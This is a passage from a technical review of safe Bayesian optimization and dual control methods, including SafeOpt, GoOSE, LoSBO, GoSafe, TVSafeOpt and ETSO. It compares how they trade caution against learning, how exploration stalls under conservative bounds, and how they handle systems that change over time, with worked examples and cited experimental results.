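### What a measurement is worth

An agent that probes deliberately needs a rule for choosing which measurement to take. SafeOpt uses the width of the confidence interval. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) still applies this rule, in its case to tuning a communication network, where an expander might be a setting that explores an area with poor coverage.

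The width of an option's interval doesn't indicate whether measuring it will be useful. In the example with five options, suppose that A turns out to be worth at least 2.6. D is worth at most 1.5, E is at a distance of 1 from D, and L is 1, so E is worth at most 2.5. Certifying E is then pointless, but D is still an expander, and SafeOpt will measure D whenever its interval is the widest.

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presents GoOSE ("goal-oriented safe exploration"), an algorithm designed to avoid such waste. GoOSE is an add-on to an ordinary learning algorithm that ignores safety, called the oracle. It keeps two sets of options. The pessimistic set contains those it has certified as safe, and the optimistic set contains those it might still be able to certify if the unknown values are as favourable as the data allow.

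The oracle suggests an option from the optimistic set, and the agent tries it if it is also in the pessimistic set. Otherwise, GoOSE ranks the uncertified options by how relevant they are to the suggestion, for example by the length of the path to it. It then finds the highest-ranked options that a safe measurement could certify, and takes the most uncertain of those measurements. It repeats this until it certifies the suggestion or establishes that it can't, in which case the oracle suggests something else. If E couldn't be the best option, a good oracle would never suggest it, and there would be no reason to measure D.

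On 800 random grid worlds where the agent had to find a safe path to a goal, GoOSE needed about 2.5 times fewer measurements than SafeMDP to find the first path. On 64 routes across maps of Mars, it needed 30 per cent of SafeMDP's measurements and 38 per cent of its computing time per step. SafeMDP can't take a goal into account, so these results mostly show how much using a goal helps. In the worst case, GoOSE may still have to explore everything it safely can, and its theorem gives the same kind of bound on the number of measurements as SafeMDP's.

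Another approach is to calculate how informative a measurement would be about safety elsewhere. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* introduced this criterion, and Bottero and colleagues developed it further. For a safe option x and any other option z, the value of measuring x is

H(z) − E[H(z) after measuring x],

where H(z) is the entropy of the question "is z safe?". The entropy is highest when z is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and zero when the agent knows the answer. The expectation averages over the results that the measurement might have. The algorithm looks for the pair of x and z with the largest value, compares it with the most it could learn about the best achievable performance, and takes the more informative measurement.

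This value depends on the quality of the measurement, unlike the width of an interval. Suppose that z is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that two safe options each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with z. The noise variance is 0.1 when measuring the first and 1 when measuring the second. SafeOpt's rule treats the two measurements as equally good, but by the researchers' approximate formula, the first removes 34 per cent of the entropy on average and the second only 16 per cent.

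On the 50 random problems, where the noise was the same everywhere, the new criterion did about as well as SafeOpt. It clearly did better than similar methods on two other problems, one with four dimensions and one with six, where measurements were noisier in one half of the space. Each of these was run 30 times. The extra calculation seems to help mainly when some measurements are much less noisy than others.

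SOOPER combines the search for information with the search for reward. Wendl and colleagues argue that an agent must actively expand what it can certify, because the best policy may not be certifiable at first. The data needed to certify it may come from places where the predicted reward is low. Many earlier methods, such as ActSafe, therefore begin with a phase of pure exploration, during which the agent may perform arbitrarily badly at its task. SOOPER instead maximises a single total, in which each step contributes

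reward + (λ₁ + λ₂) × uncertainty.

The uncertainty is the size of the model's standard deviation for that state and action. The first weight rewards exploration among certified policies, and the second rewards expansion. Wendl and colleagues derive both from their proof, so in theory the user doesn't have to guess them. But both weights multiply the same uncertainty, so only their sum affects the agent's behavior. The agent can't favor data that would help it certify a better policy over data that would only make its predictions more accurate.

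In simulation, SOOPER started with policies trained on slightly wrong dynamics. It stayed within its safety budget on all five tasks, and no other algorithm that stayed within budget on all five clearly outperformed it.

### Planning for what the data will change

Klenske and Hennig compared their approximate dual controller with certainty equivalence and with certainty equivalence plus a bonus for reducing parameter uncertainty. An oracle given the true parameters provided a lower bound on the cost. (This oracle is unrelated to the one in GoOSE.) The table gives the average cost over 50 simulated runs.

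| Task | Oracle | Certainty equivalence | With bonus | Approximate dual control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar system, two steps | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Cart, with a period when errors are free | 1.75 | 2.49 | 2.64 | 1.96 |
| Cart, with one irrelevant parameter | 7.15 | 15.72 | 20.88 | 14.33 |
| Cart, with a belief that parameters drift | 0.66 | 1.76 | 84.91 | 1.62 |

The cart moved along a rail whose slope was unknown. In the second task, it first had to hold its position precisely. Errors then weren't penalized for several steps, after which the cart had to make a series of precise movements. The dual controller waited for the penalty-free period and then explored aggressively. The controller with the bonus explored from the start, because the bonus didn't account for the upcoming penalty-free period.

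In the third task, the cart's route depended on only one of two unknown parameters. The dual controller ignored the irrelevant parameter, while the controller with the bonus sometimes learned it instead of the relevant one.

In the last task, the controllers modelled the parameters as drifting, so their estimates became less certain over time. The cart passed one part of the slope early on and then had to stay at another. The controller with the bonus kept leaving that position to update its estimates for the first part, although it no longer needed them.

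The bonus did worse than no deliberate exploration in all four tasks. This may partly be because Klenske and Hennig set its weight by hand, and a different weight might have done better. The dual controller's advantage over certainty equivalence is clear only in the second task. In the others, the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. The comparison didn't include a cautious controller, and none of the tasks had a hard safety limit.

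A hand-picked weight isn't always a problem. *An Implicit and Explicit Dual Model Predictive Control Formulation* (2022) tested a similar term on a simulated steel recycling process that had to satisfy its constraints with a prescribed probability. When the weight rose from 1 to 1,000, the average cost stayed between 24.9 and 25.3. The worst runs cost more at a weight of 1, where 1 per cent exceeded 30.8, compared with about 26 at the higher weights. With or without this term, dual control cost less than a robust controller that allowed for uncertainty but didn't probe, and satisfied the constraints just as often.

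### Why most of these rules are heuristics

A dual controller in Feldbaum's sense predicts how an action will change its belief, how the new belief will change later decisions, and whether the improvement justifies the immediate loss in performance. The safe explorers each leave out part of this calculation.

SafeOpt bases its choice of measurement only on how uncertain an option is now and whether measuring it could certify another as safe. The information-theoretic method predicts how a measurement would change the belief, but not whether the change would affect later decisions. GoOSE gathers only the safety information that its goal requires, but by default it doesn't account for the effort this takes. On the Mars maps, an older method called SEO, which does minimise this effort, used 0.7 per cent as much exploration effort as SafeMDP, while GoOSE used 12.7 per cent. However, SEO isn't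 guaranteed to find a path.

SOOPER weighs information against reward over a whole trajectory, but its uncertainty estimates stay fixed while it plans. A planned trajectory that passes through the same uncertain region twice therefore gets the full bonus for uncertainty both times, even though the agent would learn less from the second visit.

Naveed and colleagues criticise weighted bonuses because they may keep encouraging exploration after it has stopped helping with the task. Their controller, Dual-gatekeeper, makes exploration a separate decision. It generates several informative manoeuvres, each paired with a safe way to continue the mission. It rejects the unsafe pairs, then those for which

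cost so far + cost of the backup plan + extra cost of the manoeuvre

would exceed a budget. This is how *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* states the test in the earlier version of the work. From the remaining manoeuvres, the controller picks the one with the best score for reducing uncertainty, which favours quick results. If none remain, it follows the backup plan. The budget limits how much the mission can suffer, but the score doesn't measure how much the mission will benefit, so the controller may still pay for information it has no use for.

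Heuristics are useful even apart from the difficulty of computing the exact optimum, because certification happens in jumps and looking only a little way ahead can be misleading. In the earlier single-seed calculation, SafeOpt needed 19 measurements to certify the neighbouring option with β = 2. Under the initial Gaussian belief, the first measurement has only about a 0.3 per cent chance of certifying it. A planner that looked one measurement ahead would assign almost no value to expansion and might never begin. SafeOpt does begin, because its rule rewards progress towards a certificate before the certificate is within reach.

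Whether these heuristics count as dual control depends partly on the definition. Klenske and Hennig note that engineers now also use the term for methods that only approximate the optimal trade-off. They call a controller "explicit" if its cost function has an extra term for information. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover and SOOPER both receive an exploration bonus, so they would count as dual controllers under this broader definition.

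### How much is new

The case for calling safe exploration a restatement of dual control is strong when it comes to probing. Measuring an expander is a probe, and SAFE-UCB gets stuck for the same reason that a controller without deliberate probing does. If a designer replaced the safety threshold with a large penalty for crossing it, an ideal dual controller would identify which safe measurements could make better options available, without needing a separate rule for expanders.

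But a large cost isn't equivalent to a certificate. Under the Gaussian belief in the scalar system, every push has some chance of crossing the limit, so an infinite cost would forbid all of them. With a finite cost, a large enough reward could justify any risk. A safe explorer fixes the acceptable probability of failure in advance and doesn't trade it for reward. The theorems for SafeOpt and SafeMDP apply this probability to the whole run, whereas classical dual controllers minimise an average cost and may accept a bad run if the others are good enough.

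The classical formulation also doesn't require the agent to have a way back. This requirement affects what the agent should try to learn, because certifying a state is pointless if the agent could never safely leave it. In the version for finitely many states, Shinde and colleagues therefore apply their return condition to the optimistic set as well as the pessimistic one, so a state counts as potentially safe only if the agent might be able to reach it safely and return.

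The steel recycling study shows that some dual controllers had constraints before Dual-gatekeeper, so the two fields were never completely separate. The trade-off between caution and learning is old, and most safe explorers value information more crudely than the approximate dual controllers do. The safe explorers' newer contribution is their guarantees about individual trials and about being able to return. The table compares the main methods on the first two tests.

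| Method | Does uncertainty restrict action? | Does it seek information for later use? |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | No | No |
| Cautious control | Yes, weaker actions | No |
| Approximate dual control | Yes, weaker actions | Yes, valued by its effect on later costs |
| SAFE-UCB | Yes, fewer options | Only about which certified option is best |
| SafeOpt and SafeMDP | Yes, fewer options | Yes, valued by interval width |
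| GoOSE | Yes, fewer options | Yes, if the goal requires it |
| Information-theoretic safe exploration | Yes, fewer options | Yes, valued by expected loss of entropy |
| Moldovan and Abbeel's method | Yes, fewer policies | Yes, through a bonus |
| OptPess-LP and DOPE | Yes, fewer policies | Yes, through optimism about reward |
| SOOPER | Yes, earlier return to the baseline | Yes, through a bonus |
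| Dual-gatekeeper | Yes, fewer manoeuvres | Yes, within a cost budget |
| Pessimistic agent with a mentor | Yes, fewer policies | No, the mentor supplies new experience |

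## When certification is too strict for exploration to continue

The test for turn-off is whether a lack of data can cause a further lack of data. This is easiest to see when the unknown function does not change.

An agent that seems to have stopped exploring may only be slow. In the earlier example, SafeOpt with β = 10 needed 403 measurements to certify a single neighbour, but each one brought it closer to certification. A stall is permanent if no amount of further measurement of the certified options can expand the safe set, though SafeOpt may keep measuring them.

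SafeOpt stalls when the measurements it permits can provide no more information about the options outside the certified set. This differs from turn-off, because uncertainty about a certified option makes SafeOpt more likely to measure it. Trying an uncertified option would often show whether it is safe, just as a hard push would end turn-off. However, SafeOpt's rule forbids that trial, while the cautious controller is free to push hard.

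### A safe neighbour that never passes

The earlier example of a stall depended on a Lipschitz constant. Exploration can also stall under the rule from the first quadrotor tests, which uses only Gaussian-process bounds and certifies an option if its own lower bound is above the threshold.

The following numbers are again invented. Measured in prior standard deviations, the seed's value is 1 and the threshold is 0. The only other option has a correlation of 0.95 with the seed. If the agent knew the seed's value exactly, the neighbour would have a posterior mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.95²), or about 0.31. Its lower bound would be

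0.95 − 0.31β.

Measuring the seed can at most reveal its exact value, so this is the highest lower bound the neighbour can reach. The table also gives the number of measurements needed, assuming as before that the noise variance is 1 and the results average exactly 1.

| β | Neighbour's highest possible lower bound | Measurements before it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 397 |
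| 4 | −0.30 | never |

With β = 4, SafeOpt keeps measuring the seed because it is the only option it treats as safe. The standard deviation for the seed falls towards zero, while the neighbour's falls from 1 to 0.31 and stays there. Under the Gaussian belief, the neighbour then has about a 1 in 850 chance of being unsafe, which is above the limit of about 1 in 30,000 implied by β = 4.

A finer grid of options could end this stall. With the squared exponential kernel, a common choice for smooth functions, an option halfway between the two would have a correlation of 0.987 with the seed, and its lower bound could reach 0.35 even with β = 4. If its value also turned out to be 1, the agent could then certify the original neighbour. But halving the spacing of a grid with eight parameters multiplies the number of options by 256, and some options, such as combinations of electrodes, have nothing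 halfway between them.

### One number for safety and for reach

The user can't simply choose a smaller β, because SafeOpt's theorem requires a value that depends on the norm bound B. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula in which β is only slightly larger than B when there is little noise. (A reproducing kernel Hilbert space is the set of functions that have a finite norm for a given kernel.) With that paper's settings, 20 measurements of the seed would give β = B + 0.41. The neighbour in the example then passes only if B is no more than about 2.6.

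One function that fits the example has a norm of exactly 1 and a value of 0.95 at the neighbour. An engineer who knew this norm could set B = 1 and get a valid certificate. If a more careful engineer set B = 5 with the same function and data, exploration would stall permanently. But if the true norm were 10, both bounds would be too low, and certificates based on them could be false.

The assumption that prevents harm also determines how far the agent can learn. The agent can't tune this assumption by trial and error, because the first error may be the accident the assumption is supposed to prevent.

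### Constants in place of bounds

Most users of SafeOpt have avoided this dilemma by not computing β. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues examined the consequences in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. Every earlier implementation they knew of replaced the valid bounds with a heuristic, usually a constant. Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 for the quadrotor, other robotics researchers used 3, and Sukhija and colleagues used 4. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* still uses a constant, 2.

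Fiedler and colleagues first checked how often such intervals contain the true function. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and, for each, 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements. With β = 2, the function fell outside the intervals at one or more points in an average of 27 per cent of the data sets. The standard deviation was 39 percentage points, so the intervals must have failed most of the time for some functions and rarely for others.

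A confidence interval can fail without causing an unsafe trial, so a further experiment ran SafeOpt itself on 100 functions, again with a norm of 10. Each version of the algorithm ran 10,000 times per function, with 20 trials per run. The threshold was slightly below each function's average value. The seeds came from the safe interval that contained the best option, so no unsafe gap separated them from it.

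One version, Real-β-SafeOpt, computes a valid β from a norm bound and the measurements taken so far. The researchers allowed it a 1 per cent chance of failure and tried three norm bounds. In the table, performance is the value of the final best guess, on a scale where the threshold is 0 and the best option is 100.

| Version | Runs that never started (%) | Unsafe runs (%) | Unsafe runs, worst function (%) | Final performance |
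|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 1.93 | 3.95 | 28.62 | 88.75 |
| Norm bound 2.5, too low | 3.16 | 0.86 | 13.38 | 88.76 |
| Norm bound 10, correct | 30.40 | 0 | 0 | 82.45 |
| Norm bound 20, too high | 68.34 | 0 | 0 | 76.69 |

The figure of 28.62 per cent comes from the worst of the 100 functions, and the average with β = 2 is much lower. But a user has only one function and doesn't know whether it is closer to the average or the worst. With a norm bound of 2.5, the average rate of unsafe runs is below the permitted 1 per cent. The guarantee is still broken, because it applies to each function separately and the worst one exceeded the limit by a factor of 13.

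Even with exactly the right norm, nearly a third of the runs never started, and doubling the bound raised that share to more than two-thirds. The researchers warn that an overly conservative bound can leave the algorithm "getting stuck". But twenty trials are too few to tell a permanent stall from slow progress, and some of these runs might have started if given more measurements.

A reasonable estimate of the norm would solve much of the problem, but an engineer cannot tell whether the norm of a particular robot's performance function is 5 or 50. Many of the known formulas require exact values of the function, and they generally give only lower bounds on the norm, while safety requires an upper bound.

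The norm also depends on the kernel, which may be wrong too. In another test, Fiedler and colleagues gave the algorithm a length scale four times too long, so it expected the function to change more slowly than it did. They report unsafe trials in 12.57 per cent of all runs but only 9.43 per cent of those on the worst function. These figures can't both be right, since an average can't exceed the maximum, but either would be far above the permitted 1 per cent. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* describes the same trade-off for mobile-phone antennas, where a longer length scale led to more exploration but a higher risk of choosing unsafe settings.

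Better proofs can allow somewhat more exploration without any loss of safety. *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2025), for example, derives a tighter error bound for Gaussian noise, which lets an agent certify a larger region as safe.

### Safety from a slope and a noise limit

Fiedler and colleagues propose taking the norm out of the safety rule altogether. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), measures a value y at option x and then certifies any option x' for which

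y − E − L × d(x, x') ≥ h,

where E is a limit that the noise never exceeds. The true value at x is at least y − E, and the function can't fall faster than L allows, so x' must be safe. If E and L are correct, this holds with certainty and not just with high probability.

LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose among the certified options. A poor kernel or a wrong β can make this search inefficient but not unsafe, so the user can adjust both during the run. In the experiments above, LoSBO had no unsafe runs and failed to start in only 0.018 per cent of cases. Its final performance was 90.90, the highest of all.

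The conditions suited the method well. The researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10 per cent, which nobody could do with a real machine. The noise never exceeded 0.01, so allowing for its maximum made certification barely stricter.

With larger noise, the choice of E creates the same dilemma as the norm bound. Suppose that the seed's value is 1, the threshold is 0, L is 1 and the noise never exceeds 0.3. The seed's highest measurements will be close to 1.3. Measuring it repeatedly will eventually let LoSBO certify options almost 1 unit away if E = 0.3, but never more than 0.7 units away if E = 0.6. Fiedler and colleagues nevertheless suggest that users may want to set E to twice the true noise limit, as they did in their experiments. With a smaller E, a safe option near the threshold can return a measurement below it, and the false alarm might trigger an expensive emergency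 stop.

Tokmak and colleagues object that the noise limit and the Lipschitz constant are usually unknown too, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating a norm. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler and colleagues answer that a limit on slope has a clear meaning and can come from physical knowledge or an accurate simulation. This seems an advantage over the norm, because an engineer can at least argue about how fast a temperature could rise. Fiedler and colleagues also say that practitioners must judge the assumptions case by case. The guarantee doesn't cover Gaussian noise, because such noise has no upper limit.

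LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of exploration. The proof of that guarantee depends on narrower intervals leading to new certificates, and LoSBO's safety rule doesn't use the intervals. The researchers suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly on some unusual functions, though they found none.

LoS-GP-UCB, a variant for problems with more parameters, also drops expanders and chooses its measurements as SAFE-UCB does. It therefore doesn't need a grid, but it can again get stuck inside the safe set. Fiedler and colleagues argue that such underexploration may not be a serious problem in practice.

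### Estimating the norm during the run

Another approach keeps the norm bound but estimates it from the data. The obvious estimate, the norm of the posterior mean, is computable but tends to approach the true norm from below, so an agent that relied on it would be too optimistic.

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, instead generate many random functions that fit the measurements taken so far. They average the norms of these functions and add a margin for sampling error. A neural network supplies an initial estimate of the true function's norm, which the algorithm checks against the average plus margin. They prove that the estimate is high enough with a stated probability, assuming that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the true function. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail, especially if the true norm is very large and there are few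 measurements. They leave a proof that the whole algorithm is safe to later work.

In one illustration the true norm was 1, and the bound fell from 5.71 after 5 measurements to 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. If the bound fell at the same rate in the correlation example, where B can't exceed about 2.6, the agent would still be stuck after 20 measurements. It would also learn more slowly than in the illustration, where the measurements were spread at random over the whole range, because a safe agent has to stay inside its safe set.

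With few data, the estimated norm is high, which keeps the safe set small. Measurements taken close together in this small set then do little to lower the estimate. This loop resembles turn-off, although neither paper makes the comparison.

Both papers weaken the loop by estimating a separate norm for the area around the existing measurements, where the data are dense. This local norm is also often smaller, because functions tend to be most irregular where they are unsafe. For example, suppose each step multiplies a system's deviation from its target by a setting a. With a = 0.9999 the deviation slowly disappears, and with a = 1.0001 it grows exponentially. A norm for the whole range has to allow for this sudden change, even if the agent never goes near it.

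The 2025 method's proof of safety needs a different assumption, that the norm of the true function behaves like another random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. Tokmak and colleagues generate 1,000 functions and ignore roughly the 80 largest norms, so that a few outliers don't make the bound useless. With their settings, they can be 99 per cent confident that a run has at least an 89 per cent chance of containing no unsafe trial. Smaller error probabilities would give a stronger guarantee but a larger norm bound, and so less exploration.

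The researchers concede that real-world functions don't come from a known distribution, and that their assumption amounts to a prior belief about the true function. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for only two. The researchers had generated those functions in much the same way as the algorithm generates its own, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of functions.

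On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt took unsafe measurements when it assumed a norm of 1, and failed to find the best option in time when it assumed 25. The new method stayed safe and found the best option. On six simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft, SafeOpt failed often with a low assumed norm, and with a high one it mostly explored very little or stopped early. The new method improved the reward on all six without a failure. On the two tasks with the most parameters (six and eight), SafeOpt hardly explored even with a low assumed norm, because its grid was too coarse.

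Another of their examples is closer to turn-off than an ordinary stall is. They assumed a norm five times too high, and no option passed the safety test, so the algorithm couldn't take any measurements. Their version of SafeOpt tests the seeds too, whereas the original never drops them and could have gone on measuring. Without data, nothing in the algorithm can lower the assumed norm. The Martian rover was also unable to explore at δ = 1. OptPess-LP, however, can still collect data with its baseline when no policy passes its pessimistic test. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) includes an explicit check for an empty set of candidates.

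Norm estimation has not yet replaced the older assumption that a norm bound is known. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) still relies on that assumption, and *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) continues research on more reliable estimates.

### Reaching a separate safe region

If unsafe options separate two safe regions, even a perfectly chosen β may not let the algorithm get from one to the other. Data from a similar problem can help. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* starts tuning an antenna with ten data points from another antenna that has behaved similarly. In one simulation, this gave the algorithm three separate safe regions at the start, and it could explore them all. The user has to assume that antennas that respond alike to changes in one setting, such as beam width, also respond alike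 to changes in another, such as tilt. The algorithm treats the borrowed data as less certain than its own, but a misleading match could still lead it to certify something unsafe.

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses the robot's state during a trial, which SafeOpt ignores because it treats each trial as a single event with a single result. Trying out a controller takes time, so a computer can watch the robot's state and intervene before anything goes wrong.

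GoSafe first runs SafeOpt until it has explored the region around the seed. It then starts trials from different states to learn which are recoverable, meaning that it has a policy that can keep the robot safe from there. Finally, it tries uncertified policies. If the robot reaches the edge of the known recoverable states, GoSafe switches to a backup policy certified for that state. It may repeat an interrupted trial later if the set of known recoverable states has grown.

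The earlier argument that no safe method can guarantee more than SafeOpt applies only to methods that can't interrupt a trial, and GoSafe can. But GoSafe relies on more assumptions than SafeOpt. It needs a norm bound, Lipschitz constants for policies and for starting states, and continuous monitoring. The danger must also develop slowly enough for a backup policy to prevent it. For example, an electrode pattern that causes immediate pain would leave no time to switch policies.

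Under these assumptions, GoSafe has the same safety guarantee as SafeOpt. It also finds a nearly optimal policy if the best policy never takes the robot to the edge of the recoverable states that GoSafe can learn. If the best policy crosses that edge even briefly, GoSafe will interrupt it every time. Exploration can therefore still stall, but whether it does now depends on which states the robot can recover from.

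In a hardware test, GoSafe tuned two gains for a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to balance a pole attached to its end. The SafeOpt stage spent 20 trials in the first safe region and could not leave it. GoSafe then used 100 trials to learn about recoverable states before it began trying uncertified gains. It interrupted most of the trials with uncertified gains, but eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The pole never fell in several runs of the whole procedure, but the formal guarantee didn't apply because β was fixed at 3. Sukhija and colleagues later developed GoSafeOpt, an extension for systems with more dimensions.

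Baumann and colleagues also tried a standard method that accepts failures during the search. It found a similar controller after only 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and 18 trials with 7 failures in another. The pendulum survived, but the researchers point out that so many failures would have severely damaged a more fragile robot.

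## When the system changes while the agent explores

The stalls in the previous section occur even though the system never changes. Classical turn-off is worst in systems that do change, because drift adds uncertainty at every step and a controller that gathers little data can't remove it. Safe explorers face drift too, since machines wear out, batteries run down and operators change what they ask for.

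SafeOpt avoids this problem by assuming that its function is fixed, so old measurements stay valid and an option certified as safe stays certified. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) points out that SafeOpt requires a safe set that never shrinks. The algorithm ensures this by keeping only the part of each new confidence interval that lies inside the old one.

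If the function does change, this rule can discard evidence that an option has become unsafe. Suppose the threshold is 0 and an option's interval runs from 0.4 to 1.0. The option's true value then falls to −0.2, and new measurements give an interval from −0.3 to 0.5. SafeOpt keeps the overlap, from 0.4 to 0.5, so it still treats the option as safe, with less uncertainty than before.

Even the seed can become unsafe. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) gives a simulated example in which the safe region is a disc of radius 1 whose centre moves one unit away and back every 50 steps. According to the paper's formula, the seed lies outside the disc from step 18 to step 32 of each cycle, but SafeOpt treats it as safe throughout.

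### A safe set that may shrink

Li and colleagues' own algorithm, TVSafeOpt, allows for change in two ways. Its Gaussian process covers time as well as the options, so an old measurement counts for less than a recent one. In the example with the moving disc, the correlation between a measurement and the same option's current safety value is 0.61 after 15 steps, 0.14 after 30 and 0.004 after 50. The disc is back where it started after 50 steps, but the correlation is still low because the model doesn't account for the motion repeating.

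The user also supplies a limit Δ on how much any option's value can change in one step. Before each update, TVSafeOpt widens the old interval by Δ at both ends, and then keeps the part that lies inside the new Gaussian-process interval. With the threshold at 0, it certifies an option x' if some option x in the previous safe set satisfies

ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x') − Δ ≥ 0.

TVSafeOpt uses SafeOpt's rule with an extra margin for the next change. An option can now lose its certificate, even if it was a seed. TVSafeOpt otherwise chooses measurements as SafeOpt does.

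With a norm bound on the function over options and time together, and correct values for L and Δ, every option in every safe set is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The seeds must also start at least Δ above the threshold. (The paper asks only that they start above it, but its initial intervals imply the stricter condition.)

The safe set can become empty. According to Li and colleagues, this can happen because no safe option exists any more, or because safe options exist but none has a lower bound high enough to pass. The algorithm terminates in both cases.

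### How far the set shrinks

The following example, inferred from TVSafeOpt's rules rather than reported in the paper, shows when this happens. Suppose that measuring a point always raises its lower bound to 0.8, and that Δ is 0.2. If no other data help, the bound then falls by 0.2 at each step, to 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The point needs a bound of at least 0.2 to stay in the set, so it leaves at the fourth step after the measurement.

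The agent therefore has to measure each point at least every third step. With one measurement per step, it can maintain three points if measuring one gives no information about the others. If it starts with ten such points, all freshly measured, and always measures the one it measured least recently, seven of them leave the known-safe set at the fourth step and the other three can stay indefinitely.

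As TVSafeOpt's safe set shrinks, the agent measures each remaining point more often, which limits further shrinkage. Every trial still provides a full measurement, however few points remain. In a cautious controller, by contrast, caution reinforces itself because weaker pushes on the system each provide less information.

But this works only if at least one point keeps enough margin. With Δ at 0.4, the agent can maintain one point. With Δ at 0.5, even a point it measures at every step leaves the safe set at the next step, because its bound falls to 0.3, below the 0.5 it needs. The set is then empty, even if the point's true value never changed. A cautious controller that has turned off may get new data when the state drifts far enough to force it to respond. TVSafeOpt cannot restart this way, because it can certify new options only from the previous safe set.

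TVSafeOpt may also keep fewer points certified than it could. It measures a point only if that point might perform best or help certify others. A point with a comfortable safety margin but poor performance may meet neither condition and lose its certificate, even though it would have been the best fallback if the others later became unsafe.

### Results on the disc and the compressors

Li and colleagues ran TVSafeOpt and SafeOpt from the same seed in the example with the moving disc. At the three times they show, all the options in TVSafeOpt's safe set were really safe, while SafeOpt's set included many unsafe ones. TVSafeOpt's total regret was also 77.3 per cent lower. However, their formulas imply that the best option never changes and is always safe, so this test is little evidence of how well the algorithm follows a moving optimum.

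The second test simulated three gas compressors that had to meet a varying demand using as little power as possible while each degraded. Li and colleagues also included approximate optimisation, which replaces the curved safety limits with straight lines. The table compares TVSafeOpt with the other two methods.

| Compared with | Violations in the safe set | Coverage of the truly safe region | Total regret |
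|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | 73.9% fewer | 40.0% less | 74.9% higher |
| Approximate optimisation | 97.6% fewer | 61.4% less | 208.1% higher |

TVSafeOpt was much safer than SafeOpt but still had some violations. The experimental appendix describes a version without Lipschitz constants, which certifies any option whose own lower bound is at or above the threshold. If the experiments used this version, the safety theorem did not cover them.

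The higher regret is consistent with the theory. Li and colleagues prove that TVSafeOpt finds a nearly optimal option only if the functions stop changing for long enough. *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (2026) notes that when the objective keeps changing, the average regret per step generally can't go to zero, even without a safety constraint.

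The guarantee is also weak if the user allows for constant change. It compares the result with the best option that could be certified with an extra margin of ε plus the sum of all the Δs. With Δ at 0.2 for 60 steps, this sum is 12, so the comparison covers only the seeds unless some options exceed the threshold by more than 12. A useful guarantee requires Δ to be close to zero for most steps, so the user must know roughly when changes will occur.

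Treating time as a context, like the quadrotor's speed in the earlier tests, doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues point out that the contextual guarantees need each context to recur often, and a moment in time never does. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* also models options and time together. Each agent predicts its reward function one step ahead while its neighbours adjust their settings.

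### Starting again from a backup controller

The compressors keep running after the algorithm terminates, so someone still has to choose a setting for them. Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2024), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, provide one in advance. Their algorithm, Event-Triggered SafeOpt (ETSO), assumes a minimum time between changes to the system. It runs the quadrotor version of SafeOpt and compares each result with the Gaussian process's prediction. If the difference is too large, it discards all but the latest measurement, switches to a backup controller and starts exploring again.

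ETSO allows the system to change at any speed, but it assumes that the backup controller is safe in every condition that might arise and that the trigger detects every relevant change. The controller in use when the change occurs must also avoid disaster until ETSO can react. The safety proof is short because these assumptions cover most of what makes a change dangerous.

The trigger is least sensitive while ETSO is exploring, because it allows larger differences between predicted and measured results for more uncertain options. Suppose the trigger requires a difference of more than three standard deviations. SafeOpt with β = 2 can certify an option with a standard deviation of 0.3 and a mean 0.6 above the threshold. If a change then lowers the result by 0.7, the option falls below the threshold, but the trigger doesn't fire because the difference is less than 0.9. Holzapfel and colleagues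 made their trigger more sensitive than the theory requires because the theoretical limit grows over time, so later changes could go undetected.

In simulation, ETSO tuned four gains of a small quadcopter's position controller. Each run had 60 flights, with exploration in the first 15. When the researchers reduced the gains of a separate attitude controller to 65 per cent of their original values at the 30th flight, a version of SafeOpt that never stopped exploring crashed in all 50 runs. ETSO never crashed, and neither did a version of SafeOpt that stopped exploring after 15 flights. The danger came mainly from continuing to explore with an outdated safe set.

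This version of SafeOpt doesn't intersect its intervals, so its safe set could in principle have shrunk. But its Gaussian process weighted flights from before the change the same as later ones, and allowing the set to shrink isn't enough if the model keeps relying on old data.

On the real quadcopter, the researchers reduced the same gains to 40 per cent. Each version of SafeOpt crashed in 2 of 10 runs, and ETSO crashed in none. The difference could easily be luck, since a method with a 20 per cent crash rate has about an 11 per cent chance of completing ten runs without a crash. The simulated result is much stronger. In a milder test, where the quadcopter switched from a figure eight to an hourglass at constant height, performance hardly changed and ETSO correctly kept its data.

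All these changes came after ETSO had finished exploring, when its trigger is most sensitive, so the experiments don't test the case where the trigger is most likely to miss a change. Li and colleagues reject this approach for their own problem because the trigger may not work reliably during changes. Holzapfel and colleagues suggest adding GoSafe-style crash prevention where their assumptions might fail.

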